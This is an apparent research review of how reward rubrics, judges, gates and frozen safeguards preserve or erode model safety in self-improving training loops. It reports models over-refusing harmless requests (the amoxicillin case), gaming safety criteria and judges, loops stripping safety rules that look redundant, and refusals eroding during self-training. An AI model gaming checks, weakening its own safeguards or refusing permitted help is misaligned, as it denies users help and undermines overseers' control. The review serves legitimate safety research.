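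The simplest method is to add the scores, as the rule-based rewards in OpenAI's 2024 experiments did. If helpfulness has a weight of 1 and safety a weight of w, the harmful answer scores 1, the refusal 0.1 + w, and the partial answer 0.6 + w. The harmful answer scores highest whenever w is below 0.4.

| Response | Sum, w = 0.3 | Sum, w = 0.6 | Sum, w = 1 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full harmful answer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
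| Refusal | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Safe partial answer | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

At the middle setting, where w is 0.6, the safe partial answer scores highest, so the rubric looks sound, but the harmful answer still scores higher than the refusal. A model that nearly always refuses may not produce a partial answer in a given group of samples. If a GRPO group contains one harmful answer and otherwise only refusals, training reinforces the harmful answer as strongly as if the rubric had no safety criterion. For the refusal to score higher than the harmful answer, w has to be above 0.9.

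Multiplying the scores avoids this problem. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. One reward model scores helpfulness (h), another scores safety (s), and the reward is:

r = h × s

An answer with a severe safety violation gets a safety score of 0 and no reward, however helpful it is. There is no weight to tune, and the harmful answer in the example scores lower than both alternatives.

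Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores still has two weaknesses. If the judge gives a bare refusal 0 for helpfulness, the refusal earns 0, the same as the worst harmful answer, so the reward gives the model no reason to prefer refusing. An answer that breaks the rules slightly can also outscore a safe one. A fully detailed answer that scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety earns 0.7, which is more than the safe partial answer's 0.6. The safety score therefore has to fall steeply as soon as an answer contains something dangerous.

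A third option is to set a limit on harm and maximise helpfulness within it. If the limit applies to each response, it simply rules out the harmful answer, and the partial answer wins. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, instead treats harm as a cost and uses what mathematicians call a Lagrangian constraint. In such a constraint, training maximises

helpfulness − λ × (harm − limit)

and raises λ for as long as average harm exceeds the limit. When harm falls below the limit, λ comes down again. In effect this is a weighted sum that adjusts its own weight. In the example above, λ would rise past 0.4 and, if necessary, past 0.9 until the model stopped giving too many harmful answers.

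A limit on average harm is weaker than a ban. If the limit allows harm in 1% of responses, the model can meet it while answering one rare kind of dangerous request every time. Adding harmless prompts to the training set also makes the limit easier to meet without changing how the model responds to harmful ones.

### Rewarding the part that is safe to answer

Multiplication would help little if every safe response to a harmful request scored close to zero for helpfulness. OpenAI's method therefore counts both direct helpfulness, which means doing what the user asked, and indirect helpfulness, which means supporting the user's wellbeing and goals in other ways, such as explaining a refusal and offering a safe alternative. This resembles the wide reading of "helpful".

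The researchers wanted to move away from training that sorts requests into those to answer and those to refuse. In their example, OpenAI's o3, trained in that older way, fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks material but flatly refused a slightly more suspicious-sounding version that asked for the same information. Given the neutral version, GPT-5 withheld the specifics, explained why, and offered to help with safety standards and other safe parts of the task.

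To compare the methods, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. On dual-use prompts, which could have an innocent or a harmful purpose, the version trained for safe-completions gave fewer unsafe answers. On clearly harmless and clearly malicious prompts, the two were about equally safe.

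The largest change was in helpfulness on malicious prompts. The safe-completion model's safe responses scored more than a point higher on a scale from 1 to 4, where a flat refusal scores 1. Its unsafe answers were also milder on average. It did give slightly more unsafe answers to malicious requests about illegal activity, though the researchers think these extra failures were mostly less severe.

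The helpfulness averages leave out unsafe responses, so they cover somewhat different responses for each model. The comparison also replaced the whole safety-training method, including the worked examples that came before reinforcement learning, so it is good evidence for the method as a whole but can't show how much the multiplication contributed.

OpenAI's 2024 rules favoured curt refusals, whereas its 2025 method, safe-completion training, rewards refusals that give a reason and offer an alternative. A model can therefore give fewer curt refusals without becoming less safe, and a study that counts only curt refusals would wrongly conclude that safe-completion training had made the model less cautious.

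### A rubric that penalised refusing

The opposite mistake is to fix over-refusal with a general penalty on refusing. *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of this in a system that rewrites its rubric during training. The system analyses the responses of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, looks up what happened after earlier rubric changes, and edits the criteria. GPT-5.1 makes the edits, so the model in training doesn't write its own rubric.

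In one case, a user has missed a dose of amoxicillin and asks whether to double the next one. The model refuses to advise and tells the user to contact a doctor or pharmacist. The standard advice is harmless and useful: take the missed dose unless the next one is almost due, and don't double up.

The original rubric had five criteria, worth 4 points in total. The refusal plausibly meets four of them, for 3.25 points, because it avoids dangerous advice, makes no change to the dose, recommends a professional and uses cautious language. The useful answer can earn all 4 points, but it drops to 3 if a strict judge treats "skip the missed dose" as a change to the prescription. The refusal then scores higher, although nobody designed the rubric to favour refusing.

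Before revising the rubric, AMARIS retrieved a note about an earlier attempt to solve the same problem. A broad penalty on refusals had reduced them, but the model later became too direct on dosing questions that really were risky. The system therefore made narrower changes:

- It clarified that widely accepted, low-risk guidance does not count as changing a dose.
- It cut the reward for recommending a professional from 0.75 to 0.40, and the reward for cautious language from 0.50 to 0.25.
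- It added 0.90 for standard guidance that also tells the user which symptoms need medical care.
- It added a penalty of 0.75 for refusing a clearly low-risk question without offering a next step or a specific reason.

By the same count, the refusal now earns 1.90 points and the useful answer earns 4.30. The useful answer tells the user to check the label and to get help for a rash or trouble breathing, and the new rubric still gives some reward for that caution.

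The note about the broad penalty is only suggestive, because a language model wrote it during training and Wu and colleagues give no figures for how often the overly direct answers occurred. But the account is plausible, since a penalty that ignores what the user asks gives the model as much incentive to answer a dangerous question as a safe one.

A more general problem is that the rubrics lost safety criteria during training. The paper reports that over 400 steps, the average number of active safety criteria fell from 4.00 to 2.20, while the average number of criteria that reward optional extras, such as illustrative examples, rose from 1.05 to 6.55. Safety's share of all adjustable criteria fell from about 20% to 10%. AMARIS tends to reduce or remove criteria that the model already meets, so that training can concentrate on harder goals.

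Removing criteria that look redundant is sensible for formatting but risky for refusals. A safety criterion can look redundant because it is working, and the reward may start to favour harmful answers again once that criterion is gone. AMARIS partly guards against this with a few anchor criteria whose text it can't change. In the amoxicillin case, one of these forbids harmful medical advice. Wu and colleagues did not test whether refusals of dangerous requests weakened as the other safety criteria disappeared.

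Rewriting the rubric throughout training may not be necessary. On HealthBench, a medical test graded with doctors' criteria, a model trained from the start on the final rubric scored 35.5, the same as one trained while the rubric was changing. A model trained only on the first version scored 33.7. In medicine, at least, the improvement came from better criteria, and a developer could presumably work them out in one run and keep them fixed in the next. On the other benchmarks, the model trained with the changing rubric still scored slightly higher, by 0.1 to 0.4 points.

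### Which criteria matter for agents?

When a model can use tools, a safety criterion has to cover what it does as well as what it writes. Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, score an agent on tool-use safety, the safety of the inputs it gives to tools, the safety of its final response, and helpfulness. The reward is a weighted average:

R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + w₄r₄) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄)

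Each r is the score on one dimension, from −1 to 1, and is based on yes-or-no criteria written for the task. Some criteria are strict, and breaking one gives the whole dimension a penalty score. But the final step averages the dimensions, so high scores on the others can compensate. If the penalty score were −1, all four weights were equal and the other three dimensions scored 1, the agent would still get 0.5 overall.

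Loye and colleagues trained three open models on 2,353 tasks, including 2,000 harmful ones and only 118 harmless ones. They compared their rubric with a simpler rule. For harmful requests, the rule gave 1 point for refusing without using any tool and 0 otherwise. For harmless requests, it rewarded using a tool.

For Qwen3-8B, the detailed rubric cut the average risk score on four safety tests from 52.7% to 15.9%, and the simple rule about refusing cut it to 24.2%. Both lowered accuracy at calling tools by a few points, from 83.7% to 79.5% with the rubric and 80.8% with the rule. The rubric's advantage was much smaller on Qwen3-14B, where the risk score was 24.8% with the rubric and 26.4% with the rule. Simple rules can therefore reduce risk considerably, and detailed criteria do not always add much.

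Detailed criteria can reward kinds of caution other than refusal. In one test case, a user asked an agent to "clear unnecessary files". The model trained with the rubric asked for confirmation, while most of the models trained in other ways deleted files, risking permanent data loss.

The researchers retrained Qwen3-8B with each dimension removed in turn to find out which ones mattered. The safety score below is 100% minus the average risk.

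| Reward | Safety | Tool-calling accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All four dimensions | 84.1% | 79.5% |
| Without response safety | 72.1% | almost unchanged |
| Without tool-use safety | 78.4% | almost unchanged |
| Without safety of tool inputs | 90.3% | 75.7% |
| Without helpfulness | slightly higher | 77.4% |

Removing the criteria for response safety did the most damage, even though the safety criteria for tools stayed in place. Removing the criteria for tool inputs made the agent look safer but worse at its job, so they seem to partly measure competence. Each variant appears to have been run only once, so a gap of a few points could be chance.

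The researchers also checked whether the exact weights matter by comparing runs with fixed weights to runs in which a language model chose the weights for each task. Fixed weights gave safety scores 0.1 to 3.0 points higher, and accuracy at calling tools differed by a point or less. This is mildly reassuring for developers worried about setting the weights exactly right, but the researchers did not look for the point at which safety's weight becomes too low to protect refusals.

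### Separate rewards for reasoning and answers

When a model reasons before it answers, a developer can also apply different rewards to the reasoning and the final answer. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, suspected that models over-refuse because they avoid exploring harmful interpretations of a request and never work out whether a harmless one is more likely. On harmful prompts, they rewarded a small model for exploring the harmful interpretation in its reasoning and, separately, for giving a safe final answer. On harmless prompts, they rewarded it for helpfulness.

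When the sum of the exploration and safety rewards was applied to the whole response, the reasoning became more and more harmful. This spread to harmless prompts, where the answers became less helpful. Training was stable only when the exploration reward applied to the reasoning alone and the safety reward applied to the answer alone.

Kim and Kumar combined resistance to attacks and willingness to answer harmless requests into one score. The model scored 0.930 with separate rewards, 0.910 when their sum applied to the whole response, and 0.892 when the only reward on harmful prompts was for a safe answer.

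Those gaps are small, and the score can be high even when a model does badly on one of its two measures. It is a quadratic mean, the square root of the average of the squares, so a model that refused everything would get √((1² + 0²)/2), or about 0.71. The same model would get 0 on OpenAI's F1 score. The result is therefore only modest evidence that separate rewards reduce over-refusal.

The method may also interfere with monitoring. If a developer checks the reasoning for arguments against a safety rule, a model that routinely explores harmful ideas would set off many false alarms, and real warnings would be harder to spot.

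### A loop that scores safety

Most of these experiments trained a model in a single run. In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) built Self-MOA, a loop that trains a model over repeated rounds, and tested it on four models with one to two billion parameters. They first removed the models' existing safety training by fine-tuning them on harmful questions and answers, so any caution at the end would have to come from the loop.

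In each round, the system writes new attack prompts aimed at the model's current weaknesses, and the model gives several responses to each. One automated judge scores the responses for safety and another for helpfulness. After collecting about 1,000 pairs of responses, the system trains the model with an extension of DPO that handles more than one goal, then continues with the updated model. People supply the starting prompts but don't label any responses.

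The team gave safety a weight of 0.99 and helpfulness 0.01. With the scores from the earlier example, a harmful answer would earn 0.010, a refusal 0.991 and a safe partial answer 0.996. These weights rule out harm very effectively, but they barely reward a useful response more than a refusal.

Even so, the team reports that the models remained helpful. Safety improved by 41.2% on a set of attack prompts and by 35.0% on SALAD-Bench, compared with the models stripped of their safety training. The loop also outperformed training on a fixed dataset of around 70,000 human-supervised examples, with as little as an eleventh of the data.

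A self-training loop can build caution instead of eroding it if a judge scores safety and the prompts include harmful requests. The comparison is limited because these models had just lost their caution and had a lot of room to improve. The experiment can't show whether the same loop would preserve well-established refusals in a large model over many rounds, or whether a more balanced weight would work as well.

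### How models game safety criteria

Adding safety to the rubric gives the model another criterion to exploit. In the amoxicillin refusal, for example, the model earned points for caution without giving the user any of the help that should have come with it. Loye and colleagues guarded against another shortcut, in which a model leaves out its reasoning to avoid breaking a safety rule. Their reward deducts 0.6 points from any final response with no reasoning.

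A developer who tracks only safety during training could mistake a broken model for a safe one. Training GLM-4.7-Flash with DPO lowered its average risk score to 6.9%, compared with 28.2% under the paper's own method, but the model largely stopped producing usable output and scored 0% at calling tools. Training it with a single safe-or-unsafe verdict from a guard model, a classifier built to detect harmful content, had the same result.

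Gaming is harder to detect when the same judge provides both the reward and the test score. Kim and Kumar used OpenAI's moderation model both to reward safe answers and to score a test in which they started the trained model's reasoning with harmful text. Their model scored 0.901 on one set of prompts, against 0.894 when the summed reward applied to the whole response. A lead that small could come from answers that suit this particular judge rather than from safer answers. Saha and colleagues tested with different judges from the ones they used in training, which is a better method.

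Using a different judge gives only partial protection, because safety judges may share blind spots, as the judges in the school mathematics experiments did. A model could then learn to give harmful answers that all of them approve.

One remedy is to rely less on judgement. In RUBAS, ordinary programs check every criterion except whether the agent refused, and persuasive wording can't change the result of a program that looks for a forbidden tool call. This works for clearly defined actions but is much less useful for deciding whether an explanation of chemistry reveals too much.

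Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues also had people rate responses to 2,000 prompts without showing them OpenAI's safety policy. The reviewers considered 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The gains therefore don't seem to be an artifact of the automated judges. But all of these prompts concerned illegal or harmful activity, and reviewers without specialist knowledge could easily miss a dangerous technical detail.

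## Must safety be enforced outside the loop?

A loop that can change its own judge, criteria or tests probably needs at least one safeguard that it can't change, but nobody has proved that every loop does. Developers can put four different things outside the loop, and the question needs a separate answer for each because each guards against a different failure.

| What stays outside | Failure it addresses | What can still go wrong |
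|---|---|---|
| The judge and its criteria | The judge becomes harsher on refusals, or safety criteria disappear | The criteria may not mention harm, and the policy can exploit the judge's errors |
| Safety examples or a reference model | The model forgets refusals it doesn't practise, or small shifts compound | Protection may not reach requests unlike the examples, and old over-refusals survive |
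| Tests that reject a bad round | Any measurable loss of safety, whatever its cause | The tests may miss some harms or be too small to detect a change |
| Filters on the deployed model | Harmful answers reach users | The model itself may keep getting worse, and attackers can disguise requests |

Being outside the loop does not make something a safeguard, since a frozen judge with a helpfulness-only rubric can still score refusals badly.

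### The argument that isolated loops lose safety

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the most ambitious case for outside enforcement. It argues that a group of AI agents can't keep improving itself without outside input and also stay as safe as it started. Its case studies come from Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents.

They represent the human safety standard as an ideal probability distribution over all possible texts, π*, which puts nearly all its probability on a set of safe texts. The models' own distribution in round t is P_t, and the distance between the two is

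KL(π* ‖ P_t) = sum over texts z of π*(z) × log(π*(z) / P_t(z))

In each round, the models write N texts, possibly with some selection, and then train to make those texts more likely. The loop counts as isolated if

P(Θ_{t+1} | Θ_t, π*) = P(Θ_{t+1} | Θ_t)

where Θ_t stands for the models' weights in round t. In other words, for anyone who already knows the current models, knowing the human standard doesn't help to predict the next ones.

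The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, then gives

I(π*; Θ_{t+1}) ≤ I(π*; Θ_t)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The next models can't contain more information about the standard than the current ones do, just as a copy of a photocopy can't recover lost detail.

The inequality allows this information to stay the same as well as to decay, so it doesn't prove Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the information "inevitably decays". A model can also become dangerous without losing any of this information. If it started answering every request it used to refuse and refusing every request it used to answer, it would contain as much information about the standard as before, since anyone could recover the old behaviour by swapping the responses back.

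### Where the decline comes from

Explaining the decline therefore requires a second argument, about sampling. Suppose a safe behaviour appears in one in 10,000 of the models' outputs and each round uses 5,000 samples. The chance that a round contains no example of it is (1 − 0.0001)^5000, or about 61%. Training in such a round does not directly maintain the behaviour.

Wang and colleagues then assume that a behaviour fades when neither it nor anything similar appears in the sample. Under this assumption, its expected probability in the next round is at most (1 − η) times its current probability, plus a remainder term, where η is between 0 and 1. Their theorem applies once a behaviour that the standard calls for has become rare enough to be missing from the sample, along with anything similar. The behaviour then tends to fade, and the distance from the standard grows.

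This is close to assuming the conclusion. The fading is an assumption about training rather than a consequence of isolation, and the theorem doesn't show that every loop reaches that stage. The assumption covers only rounds whose samples miss the behaviour. If a model copied the frequencies in its sample, the behaviour would vanish in 61% of rounds and at least double in the other 39%, leaving its average frequency unchanged. But copying can't bring back a behaviour that has vanished, so a rare one would still usually disappear over many rounds.

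For refusals, the theorem best fits training without harmful prompts. The model then almost never gets a dangerous request to refuse, so such refusals are rare in the sample and fade through ordinary forgetting. The theorem fits less well when the prompts include many harmful requests that the model mostly refuses, because the sample then contains many refusals. These may still erode, but the cause would be a reward that favours answering.

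Safety also does not always fade as predicted when training includes no harmful prompts. OpenAI's helpfulness-only run without unsafe requests made the model safer, and Cho and colleagues found no loss of safety after reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. Neither experiment gave the model practice at refusing, although they were not isolated loops, since the rewards came from human preferences or checkable answers.

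KL(π* ‖ P_t) grows if the models become harmful, but also if they settle on fewer kinds of safe answer. A model that met every dangerous request with the same polite refusal could therefore count as drifting from the standard without causing harm. The self-rewarding loop that Fu and colleagues analysed, which rewards the model's own confidence, would plausibly narrow the answers of a model that already refuses dangerous requests in this way.

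Wang and colleagues also draw on the second law of thermodynamics and describe safety as a state of low entropy, or high order, that decays without outside energy. The analogy is only loose, because one of the failures they describe, an agent repeating the same sentence, has very low entropy, and one of their remedies is to keep entropy higher by making outputs more varied.

### Does a fixed rubric end the isolation?

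A fixed rubric with safety criteria breaks the isolation condition. People wrote it with some safety standard in mind, and it influences each new model without passing through the current model's weights. Wang and colleagues count a fixed list of safety rules as an outside intervention.

One could object that the rubric is just another part of the system. If R is the rubric and we count it as part of the system's state, the data processing inequality applies again, and the total information about the standard can't rise. But because the rubric never changes, we also have

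I(π*; Θ_t, R) ≥ I(π*; R)

in every round. The information can't fall below what the rubric itself contains, so the inequality no longer gives any reason to expect a continuing loss.

A helpfulness-only rubric also breaks the isolation condition, but not usefully, because it contains a lot of information about what people find helpful and little about harm. A safety-trained judge may add information about harm, as GPT-4o seems to when it scores ethical refusals leniently. If the policy is also the judge, both that added information and the judge's interpretation of the rubric can change every round.

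A fixed judge has a different drawback, because the model can inherit its errors. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies models that retrain on their own outputs after an outside verifier has rejected some of them. It analyses linear regression, where the aim is to estimate a set of true coefficients and the verifier accepts data points that roughly fit its own estimate. In the short run, filtering can improve the model by removing noise. In the long run, the model converges on the verifier's estimate, including its errors, and a stricter verifier changes only how fast this happens.

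Experiments showed similar patterns. An image generator that started from 500 handwritten digits produced sharper digits after 40 rounds of filtered retraining, whereas unfiltered retraining degraded them badly. This work did not concern safety, and it covers accept-or-reject filtering instead of reward maximisation. If the result carries over, a frozen judge stops the standard from drifting, but the policy ends up with whatever standard for refusals that judge applies.

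### The experiment and the forum

Wang and colleagues also ran two self-improving systems based on Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds. In one, a questioner and a solver trained each other by reinforcement learning. In the other, agents talked and stored summaries of their conversations in memory.

After each round, the team attacked the models with 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public set, using an automated search for text that gets a model to comply. In the reinforcement learning system, the average harmfulness of the responses rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the attacks succeeded more often. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, fell. The memory system lost resistance to attacks more slowly but lost truthfulness faster.

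A starting score of 3.6 means the attacks already worked well before any self-training, so the experiment provides little evidence about refusals of plainly worded requests. It had no comparison loop with an outside check, so it can't show that isolation caused the decline. Neither system used the proof's update rule, in which a model imitates its own selected outputs.

An experiment by Shao and colleagues comes closer to that rule. They collected the correct solutions that a 7-billion-parameter coding model had produced during Absolute Zero training and fine-tuned the original model on them. The model's share of safe responses on HarmBench fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after the usual reinforcement learning. This is a single comparison, and running the code provided an outside check on correctness, but the result suggests that fine-tuning a model on its own correct solutions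 can reduce safety especially sharply.

The researchers also inspected the self-generated data and found nothing openly unsafe, so the first remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, a verifier that removes unsafe text before each update, would have had nothing to remove. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also found that agents became less safe while learning from harmless experience. It attributes much of the decline to experience that emphasises carrying out tasks, which is a push towards acting rather than a loss of rare samples.

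The case studies from Moltbook are weaker evidence. In one, an agent invented a religion called Crustafarianism and others joined in. In another, agents added details to a plan for destroying human civilisation. Wang and colleagues treat the forum as a closed system, but *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that anyone with an API key could post as any registered agent. *When Agents Talk* (2026) says that people configure the agents' core behaviour and cites an estimate that most active accounts may involve human influence.

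### Safety examples in the training data

To stop refusals from fading, a developer can keep training the model on them. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested an early version of this idea in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, fine-tuning a base LLaMA model on 20,000 general instructions plus between 100 and 2,000 examples of safe responses to harmful instructions.

Without safety examples, the model responded unsafely to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions the team checked by hand. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples, roughly 3% to 5% of the general data, made responses substantially less harmful without lowering scores on general tests. But with 2,000 examples, the model gave overcautious responses to more than half of 50 harmless XSTest questions.

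Examples phrased as questions ("How do I break into a house?") also protected less well against commands ("Write a guide to breaking into a house") than examples phrased as commands did. The model started with no refusals and learned them in one round of training, so the experiment doesn't show how many examples a loop would need to preserve refusals a model already has.

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues found that mixing in a few good examples can fail to stop misbehaviour from spreading. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, which tends to make a model misbehave on other subjects too, and tested seven ways to confine the misbehaviour to medicine. They had only about 300 examples of good behaviour. Adding these to the training data did not help, and giving them more weight helped but made the model worse at the medical task.

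A drift penalty on the same examples did better. Training minimises

loss on the new task + λ × KL divergence from the original model on the good examples

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The usual reference-model penalty applies only to the training prompts, but this one can cover dangerous requests even when the loop never trains on them.

It still left a trade-off between learning the task and staying aligned, and the choice of examples mattered. In a second experiment, a small Gemma model became sycophantic after learning to find greatest common divisors from data in which the user was always right. Examples of correcting users about divisors stopped it from agreeing with wrong answers about divisors, but examples about capital cities didn't. A developer might therefore need examples of refusals from every area of harm that matters.

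Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, partly disagree about which method is best. In their comparison, a KL penalty prevented broad misalignment but hindered learning when a harmless task required behaviour very different from the original model's. The best overall results came from choosing examples to which an aligned model assigned much higher probability than misaligned models did.

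The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Kaczér and colleagues applied the penalty to the task data, where it directly opposes what the model is supposed to learn. Their random examples also gave only mediocre protection, consistent with the failure of simple mixing in the other study. But their best method excluded refusals from the chosen examples, because refusals ranked so highly that including them made the model's answers to general questions less coherent. The method may therefore protect a model's general character better than it protects the model's refusals. Neither study ran a self-training loop.

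### Repairing the damage afterwards

Shao and colleagues tried to restore safety after self-improvement had weakened it. For the model whose weights had changed, they ran DPO on 1,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers from an existing dataset. For the agent with a memory and the automatically designed workflow, they only added instructions, such as telling the workflow's final step to avoid unsafe solutions.

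| What had changed | Measure | Before | After self-improvement | After repair | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Safe responses on HarmBench | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% | 72% |
| Memory | Malware requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Workflow | Malware requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |

Retraining recovered the largest share of the loss it addressed, but that loss was only 18 of 400 responses, so chance could account for much of the difference. The memory agent solved just as many software problems with the instructions as without them, but the instructions left most of the damage in place. Shao and colleagues point out that retraining needs human supervision and outside data, and that somebody has to notice a fault in a workflow before writing an instruction to fix it.

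### Gates that reject a bad round

It may be better to stop a harmful update before it takes effect. Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Enmo Safety*, built a loop that improves the instructions and checks around a model while the weights stay fixed. In each round, a second model reads recent failures and proposes one change. A gate compares the old and new versions on prompts kept out of the loop's other steps, and accepts the change only if:

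- unsafe responses don't increase;
- refusals of harmless prompts increase by no more than 2 percentage points; and
- at least one of these two measures improves.

In the first run, nine of eleven distinct proposals failed. Fixed limits on the proposals' content blocked five before any testing, four of them for wording that weakened safety. The gate rejected another four, two of which would have raised measured harm.

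This protection may make the model refuse more harmless requests, but the evidence is mixed. With a later version of the system, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 61.5% of harmless tool-use tasks, up from 42.3% without it. After the team corrected its judging method and tested 290 new prompts, the model refused 28.0% of the harmless ones with or without the system. Most of the differences in safety were also too small to rule out chance.

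The gate's test prompts did not reveal every harm. Both changes it accepted discouraged refusals, and Haiku then wrote some persuasive political misinformation that it had refused to write before. The gate had also tested the changes only on Haiku. On GPT-5.3-Codex, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 1.3% to 10.7%, though this too could be chance.

A gate can also be too strict. In a later round, this one rejected a redesign because Haiku gave one more unsafe response, even though the redesign produced the best safety result for GPT-5.3-Codex on the new prompts. The gate also compares each version only with the previous one, so small permitted losses can add up. Ten accepted changes could in principle raise refusals of harmless prompts by 20 points. Comparing each version with the original as well would catch this.

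Formal work on gates explains why such errors are hard to avoid. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) requires that a gate's probabilities of accepting an unsafe change add up to a finite total over all rounds, while the gate still accepts infinitely many improvements. A constant error rate fails this test. If a loop proposed one unsafe change per round and the gate wrongly accepted 1% of them, the chance of accepting at least one in 100 rounds would be 63%. Real loops stop after a limited number of rounds, so the result is mainly a concern for very long runs and does not justify removing gates.

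*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that, in general, no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and nothing else. Limiting the tests and the number of proposals makes a guarantee possible, but only for the measured score, which can rise in every round while the true score falls.

### Safeguards that look unnecessary

In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) identified a loss that even a careful gate can miss. They gave an agent four overlapping written rules against using another person's login details. For the model they used, either of two of these rules was enough on its own to prevent this. Deleting one rule therefore caused almost no measurable harm, and the gate's decision depended mainly on whether the agent completed more tasks. They ran 411 loops across this environment and a second one, most with one proposed rule deletion per round.

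A simple gate that accepted any improvement in task success left the agent unprotected in five of six loops with the login rules. A stricter gate, which ran 120 harm tests on each version it audited, kept all six loops safe under the original model but allowed most of the spare rules to be removed. Qwen3-30B, a weaker model, misused login details in 21% of runs when given the final instructions.

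More testing sometimes made the loops less safe. When a safety rule slowed the agent down, testing on more tasks made the benefit of deleting the rule easier to detect. At one level of slowdown, a gate that used 20 tasks kept all six loops protected, while the same gate with 40 tasks protected none.

Preventing the loop from editing the safety text worked better. In four loops where a model otherwise rewrote the instructions freely, freezing the safety rules preserved all of them, and these loops had the highest task success of any with free rewriting. In the second environment, freezing only the most important rule kept all six loops protected but lowered task success by 5 percentage points.

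Because So and colleagues planted most of the deletions themselves, their results don't show how often real systems lose safeguards this way. AMARIS, a system that rewrites its own rubric, showed a similar tendency when it removed safety criteria that the model already met. Freezing a rubric is straightforward, but freezing refusals learned in training is harder because a developer can't lock the relevant weights as they can lock text. The nearest equivalent is perhaps a penalty on drift in the model's responses to dangerous requests.

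### Do fixed checks go stale?

The best argument for scoring safety inside the loop is that fixed checks cover only the harms somebody anticipated. Wang and colleagues concede that fixed rules can't handle many new or context-dependent risks.

The keyword filter in Khan and colleagues' system flagged 38.7% of attack prompts in plain text but only 0.4% after simple disguises, such as replacing letters with numbers. When the filter found nothing, the system sent the model a message that said so and encouraged it to complete the task. Claude Haiku 5.5 then carried out 16% of disguised harmful tool-use tasks, but none without the system. Rewording the message fixed this but increased refusals of harmless tasks. The wider system still cut unsafe responses significantly on the two weakest of six models, so fixed protection can be worth having where a model's own refusals are poor.

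Fixed tests also become outdated. Khan and colleagues cite earlier work in which measured safety kept falling as the tests became harder, which implies that a fixed test overstates safety. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a "safe-by-coevolution" approach, in which safety has to develop alongside capability. Shao and colleagues also call for safeguards that change with the agent. They recommend tests before each update, a way to return to an earlier version, and human review of any attempt to alter safety constraints.

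These recommendations are compatible because the test cases can change while the standard stays fixed, as in the Self-MOA loop. Khan and colleagues' loop also made harder versions of prompts it had handled well, but it couldn't loosen the rule for accepting a change.

Another compromise is to let the loop make its safety rules stricter but never weaker, as in the system that *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes. Software exhaustively checks a simplified model of that system to verify that no action can bypass the safety rules. This approach suits clearly defined actions better than conversation. If refusals could only become more common, the loop could never correct an over-refusal. People would have to approve any loosening, and the loop would lose some of the independence that made it attractive.

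It is still unknown whether safety can last when no human input reaches a loop's goals, feedback, updates or actions. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (November 2026) lists this as an open question. The reported losses of safety come mostly from loops that nobody designed to preserve it, so they are weak evidence against a loop that scores safety carefully. But the survey notes that safety-oriented loops such as FailBank rely on a teacher model fixed in advance, so their results can't show that a loop would stay safe on its own feedback.
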